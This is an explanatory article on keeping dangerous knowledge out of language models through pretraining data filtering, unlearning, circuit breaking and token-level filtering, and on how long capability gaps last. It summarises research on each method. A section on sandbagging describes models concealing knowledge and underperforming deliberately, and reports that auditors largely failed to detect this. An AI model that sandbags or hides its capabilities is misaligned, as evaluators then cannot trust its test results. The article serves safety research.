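# Training AI models with limited knowledge, and how long capability gaps between models last

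## What it means for a model to lack knowledge

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Such models learn from very large collections of text, and along with grammar they pick up chemistry, case law, football results and virology. Developers do not always want a model to have all of this knowledge. A laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download might want it to know school biology but not the details that would help someone make a virus spread better, and might keep those details in a second model open only to vetted researchers. Developers can try to do this by leaving the texts out of training, confining a subject to a part of the model that they can switch off, erasing it after training, or keeping facts in a database outside the model. Whether any of these methods works depends on what it means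 for a model to know something, which is not fully settled.

### Weights and prompts

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine its predictions. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This reduces the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The model learns facts only through these adjustments. For example, sentences about France are easier to predict if the weights link "the capital of France" to "Paris", so many small adjustments gradually form that link. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes all of a model's knowledge as statistical associations of this kind between tokens. Fine-tuning,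 further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, adjusts the weights in the same way.

Researchers have some idea where the associations are stored. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) summarises work that treats the feed-forward layers, one of the main building blocks of these networks, as associative memories, and that has changed particular facts there without retraining the whole model. Still, the weights make a poor database. A database returns the same entry however you query it, but Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a fact a language model learned on one task often failed to appear on another, and that different tasks relied on different sets of parameters for the same fact. Facts also share parameters with general language ability, and *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025)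 attributes the limits of existing deletion methods to that overlap. A fact in the weights also has no source attached, so, as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out, nobody can cite, audit or cleanly retract it.

A model can also use information that appears only in its prompt. If a user pastes in a paper on influenza, a model that has never read any virology can give sensible answers about it, because the prompt contains the answers. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) uses the term contextual knowledge for this and parametric knowledge for what is in the weights. Pasting in the paper doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation starts without the paper. A search tool has much the same effect as pasting. So even if a developer takes a subject out of the weights, the model may still be able to use a text about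 it.

### Four states that look alike

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose four models all fail to answer the question.

- One never learned the fact, because no text in its training data mentioned it.
- Another learned it and then lost it through unlearning, which is any change to a trained model that stops it from showing knowledge it had acquired.
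- Another has the fact and refuses to say it, because its developer trained it to decline questions about bands.
- The last has the fact and conceals it. It names the wrong band, or replies that it does not know.

Unless the wording reveals a refusal, as it sometimes does, a user who sees only one reply can't tell whether a model never learned a fact, lost it, is refusing to share it or is concealing it. The model lacks the knowledge only in the first two cases, where its weights do not hold the fact and no rephrasing of the question will bring it out. Refusal and concealment change the output but leave the fact in the weights. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More, No Less* that safety measures generally have the same limitation. Capabilities remain in the weights after safety training, output filters and attempts to steer a model's internal activity, they write, and some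 prompts or enough repeated tries can activate them.

Models often fail to produce facts they know, so failed recall is easily mistaken for missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it inside the Wikipedia passage it came from, and as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which swap what is given with what is asked for. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of them but could not recall 25–33% without first working through intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that on an average of 7.2% of questions, a model fully knew an answer by the paper's measure but was extremely unlikely to produce it, even in 1,000 attempts. A wrong answer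 is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, which matters a lot to a developer who hopes that a dangerous fact is missing.

Deliberate concealment, called sandbagging, is even harder to rule out. Researchers usually study it with password-locked models, which they train to do badly on a subject unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to confirm that the ability is there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team built five models, two of them sandbagging and three harmless, and another team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. When the rules also allowed them to train the models, they classified two correctly.

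*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether classifiers could detect models that were hiding their knowledge of a subject, such as athletes or wars, from short stories the models wrote about something else. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time when the models had been trained to conceal, mostly because the training also made their writing clumsier and more repetitive. Accuracy fell to 63% when the models had only been prompted to conceal, and was no better than chance on Llama 3 70B and three of OpenAI's GPT models. Test scores can in principle reveal concealment too. A model that knows nothing should get a quarter of four-option questions right, and scoring well below that requires knowing which answers to avoid. But when the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) were told to underperform, they drifted towards particular positions in the list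 of options rather than avoiding the right answers.

Sandbagging can occur without a scheming model or a dishonest developer. Taylor and colleagues name shallow unlearning as one way to create it by accident, when a developer tries to remove a capability, only suppresses it, and then reports it gone. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given piece of unlearning removed the capability or only hid it.

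### Why one model may not suit every user

Much of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Vaccine makers and weapon makers need some of the same knowledge about a virus, and a network's defenders study the same flaws as its attackers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) attributes the difficulty to missing context, because the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. An AI system that sees only the request will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. Withholding the knowledge from everyone would stop the system from helping dangerous users, but it would also deny help to legitimate ones such as virologists.

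The principle of least privilege, a computer security rule from the 1970s, holds that a person or program should have only the permissions that the task requires. A hospital receptionist, for example, can open the appointment book but not the psychiatric notes. Language model deployments mostly don't follow this principle. Rauba and colleagues observe that a typical provider runs one set of weights behind one access point, so someone who wants help with a cover letter uses the same weights as a biochemist.

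Applied to models, least privilege would give different users versions of a model with different capability profiles, meaning lists of what each version can do. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers serve an unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted original to approved users such as security professionals and virology researchers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sketches the same arrangement and warns that unlearning applied to every copy could leave a model useless to legitimate researchers. A cruder option is to weaken the model's general ability for users the provider does not trust. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on cyber defence, notes that controls on general ability are more readily available but have unwanted side effects, while controls on one domain are narrower and in some cases still need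 research.

The cleanest way to make several profiles is to train several models, each on data with different subjects left out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) judge this too expensive for the largest models and propose a single model with removable modules. Rauba and colleagues instead rewrite a model's weight matrices as sums of simpler pieces in a fixed order, and the provider chooses how many pieces to use for each request. Using all of them restores the full model, while using fewer shrinks the range of computations the model can carry out. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen capabilities this way with limited damage to others. The provider's servers still hold every piece, so the gap exists only for the user and lasts only while the provider controls the setting.

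### Measuring a gap

The forget domain is the subject that a developer wants a model not to know. The retain domain covers the subjects that the model should know as well as it would have without the intervention. Researchers usually compare the model with a baseline model of the same design trained on all the data. They have three main ways of making this comparison.

The most direct measure of missing knowledge is loss on text from the domain. A model without virology knowledge should predict virology papers worse than the baseline does and predict everything else about as well. Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the same difference may represent a few training steps or thousands. Roland and colleagues therefore convert the tested model's loss into a compute ratio, which is the share of the baseline's training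 compute at which the baseline reached the same loss.

In a hypothetical example, a baseline model trains for 10,000 steps while its developers record its loss on virology text. A filtered model of the same design, trained without virology, finishes with a loss of 2.40 on that text. The baseline reached 2.40 at step 6,500, so the filtered model's compute ratio on virology is 6,500 divided by 10,000, or 0.65. In practice, Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss about 100 times, fit a smooth curve to the measurements, and read the step off the curve. The curve is L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α, where L is loss, s is the training step, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. On a retain domain, the ratio should be close to 1, and it can exceed 1 if the filtered model beats the baseline.

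Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model can learn to predict without ever seeing the subject. A ratio of 0.65 therefore does not mean that the model knows 65% of virology. Zero would be the ideal score on a forget domain, but a model that knows nothing about the subject will normally score well above zero.

Benchmark questions come closer to knowledge in the everyday sense. The usual set for biology is WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark published by Li and colleagues. The full benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover material that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, because publishing the real weapons knowledge would defeat the purpose. Li and colleagues also removed anything sensitive or export-controlled.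 One question asks which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. A high score shows less, since the model may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan.

WMDP-Bio can overstate how much biology a model with knowledge gaps knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model could score in the forties without knowing any biology. They made two stricter versions of the benchmark. The first keeps 868 questions, after they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together; the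 researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

Loss and benchmark scores measure only what a model shows, so a model that conceals its knowledge can do badly on either. In a recovery test, researchers fine-tune the model on text from the forget domain and measure how much data it takes to bring the knowledge back. If the model had the knowledge all along, very little data is enough. In the auditing game, a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, and one example is too little to teach a model a subject like virology. Quick recovery is not conclusive evidence of concealment, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that came to sandbag in some other way.

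Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so a claim that a gap resists fine-tuning means little without the amount of text used in the recovery test. Researchers choose that amount based on the attacker they have in mind. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on about half a million tokens to represent an attacker with modest resources, and they expect that one with much more could partly recover the knowledge even from filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues use up to 305 million tokens, about six hundred times as many.

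### Two kinds of gap

People use "capability gap" for two largely unrelated things. The first is a difference between two versions of a model from the same developer, where the public version lacks knowledge of a subject that the restricted version has. The developer created this gap on purpose and could close it at any time. It has no set duration, but it stops limiting access to the knowledge once someone adds that knowledge back to the public version or obtains the restricted one.

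The other gap is between a leading developer's models and everyone else's. The weaker model lacks an ability because its makers have not yet managed to build it, and they are usually trying to. The measure of this gap is the lag, the time until another developer's model matches a capability that a leading model showed first. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, trailed closed ones by six to twelve months.

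Removing knowledge from a public model protects people only until a rival releases a comparable model that has it. If a developer removes virology from its public model and a rival then releases an equally strong one with the virology left in, the first model still lacks the knowledge, but the removal no longer protects anyone, because a person who wants the knowledge will use the rival's model. This can happen within a year, even if the removal was perfect.

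Four questions apply to any model that supposedly lacks some body of knowledge. Is the knowledge absent from the weights, or does the model only fail to show it? How much computing did the removal take, and how much did it weaken the model in neighbouring subjects that the developer wanted to keep? Can the knowledge come back, and how much data or effort would that take? How long does the gap last before another developer's model makes it irrelevant?

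## Deep Ignorance: a model trained without text on biological threats

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model's weights is to remove it from the training text, which developers call data filtering. For years hardly anyone outside the large companies studied this in public, because a proper test requires training several language models from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025) reports such a test by researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained one model on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents about the biology behind biological threats, then tried to give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

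O'Brien and colleagues had open-weight models in mind. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo the safeguards developers add after pretraining, such as training a model to refuse. The researchers reasoned that an attacker would find it much harder to get knowledge from a model that had never learned it.

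### How the filter works

The filter either keeps or removes a whole document from the training data. Running a large model on all of the more than 400 million documents would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a keyword search followed by a small classifier.

The keywords come from the 24,453 biomedical papers that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of the forget domain for WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues held some of these papers back for testing and gave 15,231 others to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with instructions to pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, Llama classified each term on its own as related to biological risk or not. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in forget-domain papers. This left 6,178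 terms, including "viral evolution" and "memory b cells".

A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the training data. About 92% of the web documents pass this check, which takes almost no compute because it is only a text search. The rest go to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents to tell forget-domain text from everything else. Most of the expert-labelled examples were journal articles, which are very different from most web text, so the researchers had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles. The classifier gives each piece of a document a probability of belonging to the forget domain, and the filter removes the document if any piece scores above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred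 losing harmless documents to keeping forget-domain ones.

Filtering adds little to the compute needed for training. The researchers estimate the training compute for one model as 8.32 × parameters × tokens, or about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training compute, and about half of that went to generating examples for the classifier. Training a separate model for each version is a larger expense, and each run here took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A developer who wants both a filtered public model and an unfiltered restricted one has to pay for two runs.

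### What the filters took out

All the models have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing, a shorter final stage in which developers use better and more specialised text. Here, half of the annealing data was more web text, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia and example instructions with answers. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the baseline, so the amount of training data does not explain any drop in their performance.

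O'Brien and colleagues mainly compare two filters. The strong filter removes every document that contains two or more terms from the keyword list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it removes a document flagged by the keyword list only if the classifier also flags it, which reduced the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%.

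Much of the text the filters removed had nothing to do with biological threats. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to stop people from reverse-engineering software. On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those in the forget domain, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were in that domain. The researchers did not measure leakage in the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

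Every filter that works on whole documents faces this trade-off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes it as a choice between keeping some dangerous text and losing some that is useful for general ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead, since unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents. Still, losing useful text did surprisingly little damage in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues write in their plain-language account of the study that they came away thinking removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

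### What the filtered models knew

These are the percentage scores of the unfiltered baseline and the two filtered models. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, without guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
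| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The first two rows use the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio because the ordinary score is hard to interpret. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark. The baseline scored only seven points more, at 52.8%, and the filtered models scored below it, at 40–41%. To find guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the questions. Each model got at least half of the benchmark right, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, almost a third of the total. One stricter version removes these 405 questions, on which the baseline scored 73%, compared with 43% on the rest. The other version scores answers separately and leaves out only the 197 questions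 that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

The two corrected tests give different estimates of how much the filtered models know. With the guessable questions removed, the filtered models still score about halfway between chance and the baseline. With answers scored separately, they score at chance or just above it. The difference may arise because a model with some general biology can rule out implausible options when it sees them together, or because some text from the forget domain got through the filter. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower just because they were unused to multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the baseline and the weak-filter model on nearly 100,000 questions from other subjects, and both gained only about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the filtered model's lower score most likely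 reflects missing knowledge of biology.

The weak filter caused almost no measurable loss in the retain domain on these benchmarks. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is odd, and a single run is too little evidence that filtering caused it.

School biology matters more because it is closely related to the filtered material. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU. They show the result only in a chart, without numbers, and describe the effect of filtering on general capabilities as minor. They left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of this comparison because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for a check on side effects, but it means the comparison doesn't count any loss of the ordinary virology a medical student would need.

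### Trying to put the knowledge back

To test whether the models could recover the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on papers about the topics that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed clearly below the unfiltered baseline. The earlier tests of this kind that the researchers found ran for at most 3,000 steps. They report that filtering outperformed safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten.

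Deep Ignorance compares filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards. Circuit breaking adds small trainable matrices at several layers of a finished model. When the model reads text from the forget domain, training pushes its internal activity at right angles to the original activity, so that the model can no longer process the subject properly. On other text, training keeps the activity unchanged. Before any tampering, circuit breaking works about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when answers were scored separately.

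Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. A small amount of training on forget-domain text brought the circuit-broken model back to the baseline's level. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. These results are consistent with circuit breaking leaving the knowledge in the weights and only disrupting the model's access to it.

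Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the model more resistant than filtering alone did to prompts containing worked examples and to direct manipulation of its internal activity. Circuit breaking also helps with a weakness of filtering, which does not stop a model from using a paper that someone pastes into the prompt.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the forget-domain papers in two ways. One set contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other was close to nonsense, full of references to school-level cell biology. O'Brien and colleagues mixed these documents into the annealing data, expecting a misinformed model to be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests they raised scores more often than they lowered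 them. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better, and that errors scattered at random across thousands of papers did not form a coherent false belief.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a more recent attempt to improve on filtering, had more success. It filtered out medical text and also alternated normal pretraining with gradient ascent on that text, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting it. A model with a billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to reach an unfiltered model's loss as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger gradient ascent makes the model somewhat less accurate on text it is still meant to predict well, though this trade-off improved with model size.

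O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning isn't a large amount, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In the plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues therefore call the model resistant to tampering rather than robust to it. They expect that enough good data would defeat the filter, but hope it holds against people who have little.

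### How far the result carries

The models are small, handle only text, and have no training as chat assistants. They are also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72%. Anyone could already download the Llama model in 2025, so the filtered models did not keep knowledge of biological threats from anyone, but they are useful as an experiment.

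WMDP-Bio tests only proxy knowledge, which is background knowledge for dangerous work. It doesn't test whether the model could plan an experiment, interpret a photograph of one or use laboratory software. A much more capable model might also make up for missing facts in ways that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain things. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's 1.7-billion-parameter models, including one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than the unfiltered version, and it was easier to get to comply with a prompt full of examples. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help from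 almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering appears more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since become more pessimistic. In a post on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had been too optimistic, and argued that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the filtered information in a prompt. A footnote in the paper had played down the danger from prompts, on the grounds that a person with a search tool could read the material without a model's help. O'Brien now considers this a mistake from the chatbot era. He points out that he knows how to code and still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic,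 a model could help someone a great deal with material they already have.

Another objection, from a reader of his earlier summary, is that a model that knows enough chemistry and physics might work out the missing knowledge itself, and that the only way to prevent this would be to remove the chemistry and physics too, or to make the model worse at reasoning. The study can't settle this because its models are too weak to attempt it. If the objection is right, filtering will become less effective as models improve, even if the filters get better.

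### Anthropic's experiment

Two weeks after OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, Anthropic reported its own test of filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They too trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples.

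Chen and colleagues spent most of their effort choosing a classifier. They compared several, from a simple search for the names of dangerous items to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag. Claude did best on a test set of model-written documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Running Claude over the entire training corpus would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned a much smaller model, which scored 0.94. They also tried to make the filter more accurate by having Claude double-check what the small model had flagged, but models trained on the result did slightly better on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written documents in the test set.

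With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, they express the result as the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

That is a reduction of one third. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. A more aggressive filter lowered chemistry and biology scores the most.

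By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* leaves 0.50 on WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions, and 0.16 with answers scored separately. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and filters all differ. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored so close to chance that it had little knowledge to remove, and it scored well below the longest-option rule on the biology questions. Chen and colleagues report the one-third reduction for one of the several filter settings they tried, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. They left recovery by fine-tuning to future work, so their result doesn't show how well the gap would survive in an open-weight model.

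### What developers disclose

OpenAI has released two open-weight models trained on filtered data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

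OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level for biology and chemistry on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. The result does not show that the filter was responsible, because the test did not include an unfiltered gpt-oss. OpenAI also found that on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without any such training, so people could get much of the same help from other models.

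O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no developer that reported filtering its training data had explained its method, said how much data it removed or measured the effect precisely. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

Disclosures from autumn 2026 are uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on filtering pretraining data for safety, but the filters it describes remove duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The developer plans to add filters aimed at individual harms later. Readers therefore can't assume that a model lacks any dangerous knowledge just because its developer "filtered pretraining data for safety".

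Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave more detail in October 2026 about Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The forget domain here was hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot kept general coding but removed material on security vulnerabilities from its mid-training text (mid-training is another name for annealing) and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

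Moonshot also published a comparison with a similar version trained without these measures, which OpenAI had not done. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro succeeded 81.0% of the time and the unrestricted version 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro clearly still has the skill, and it outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot acknowledges that the model can still find security flaws, as ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports.

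At least two things could explain why the effect was so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. If Moonshot filtered only the two later phases, the main body of pretraining text may still have contained plenty about hacking. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the facts in WMDP-Bio come from a fairly separate body of papers. O'Brien called the results pretty weak and was unhappy that headlines presented them as a curb on hacking. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and its figures describe the model before anyone outside the company could fine-tune it.

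## Removing medical knowledge token by token, and what changes as models grow

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's GPT-2, compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to measure whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. *Deep Ignorance* could not measure this because it used only one model size.

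The forget domain was medicine, and the most closely watched retain domain was biology. Medicine stands in for weapons knowledge because models this small know too little about weapons to measure the effect of removing that knowledge, but they do learn some medicine. The forget domain includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and non-medical genetics.

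### What a stray phrase can teach

Models learn token by token, so a medical sentence in an article about farming can teach a model medicine just as a textbook sentence can. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of these quoted a little French, and the model picked up basic French from the quotations.

Medical text is scattered in the same way. One web page in their data praises hydroponic farming for saving water, and mentions in passing that E. coli and salmonella have become more common in fresh vegetables. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The remaining documents, around 40%, contain a small amount of medical text, and a document filter has to keep or discard each one whole. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, and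 only half of the tokens in those were medical.

They tried two ways of filtering tokens that a classifier had marked as medical, such as "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and then drove home".

With loss masking, the model still receives the whole sentence as input, but it isn't trained to predict the marked words. It can use the phrase as context for predicting "and then drove home", so it may learn something about what a catheter is because that helps it predict the words that follow.

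With removal, a placeholder also replaces each marked token in the text the model reads. The model never sees the word "catheter" there, so removal takes out more medical knowledge, but the gaps make the surrounding text less coherent.

### Labelling the tokens

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and people rarely label text that finely. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting language models' internals. When a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the list from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match a recognisable topic.

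Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the descriptions to identify the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 left, ranging from general health information to research on a single drug. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above their average. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature is active at all, and keeps spreading until nothing changes. The spreading labels the whole phrase "inserted the catheter", for example, rather than just its last word.

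The researchers labelled only 128,000 documents this way, then used a sample of 8.2 million tokens from them to train a classifier that needs much less compute. A classifier must use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. Theirs combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien and colleagues had used for *Deep Ignorance*.

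### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford measure the effect as a slowdown, which is the compute used by the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. This is the inverse of the compute ratio, so a slowdown of 30 equals a ratio of about 0.03. They read the slowdown off a curve through unfiltered models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues follow a single baseline through its training.

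At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering caused one of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns were smaller for smaller models. Following a common rule, training data grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters, far below the 61 million of the smallest models in the main comparison. The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30 because it depends on how the baseline curve behaves at very small sizes.

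The choice of test text also affects the measured slowdown. The researchers used their labelling method to remove tokens unrelated to medicine from the medical test articles. This keeps ordinary English from diluting the result, but it means they measured loss on the kind of token the filter was built to catch. If the method overlooks some part of medicine, the test may overlook it too.

Exam questions are a more independent check. After training in how to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, from the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. When token and document filtering reduced 521-million-parameter models' performance in medicine equally, token filtering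 reduced their performance in biology less.

The loss is clearer in free-form answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the removal model answered that a cold is a lack of heat. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the medical answers, and the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the baseline according to the paper's main text, or as little as a twentieth as often according to a chart caption.

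Filtering has to start early. When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown shrank by a factor of about ten. This fits the weak result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, if Moonshot did filter only the later phases. For a developer who wants two versions of a model, Rathi and Radford suggest training one filtered model and then adding the missing subject to a copy for trusted users, which would avoid a second full training run. They expect adding the subject to be fairly efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

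### Bringing the medicine back

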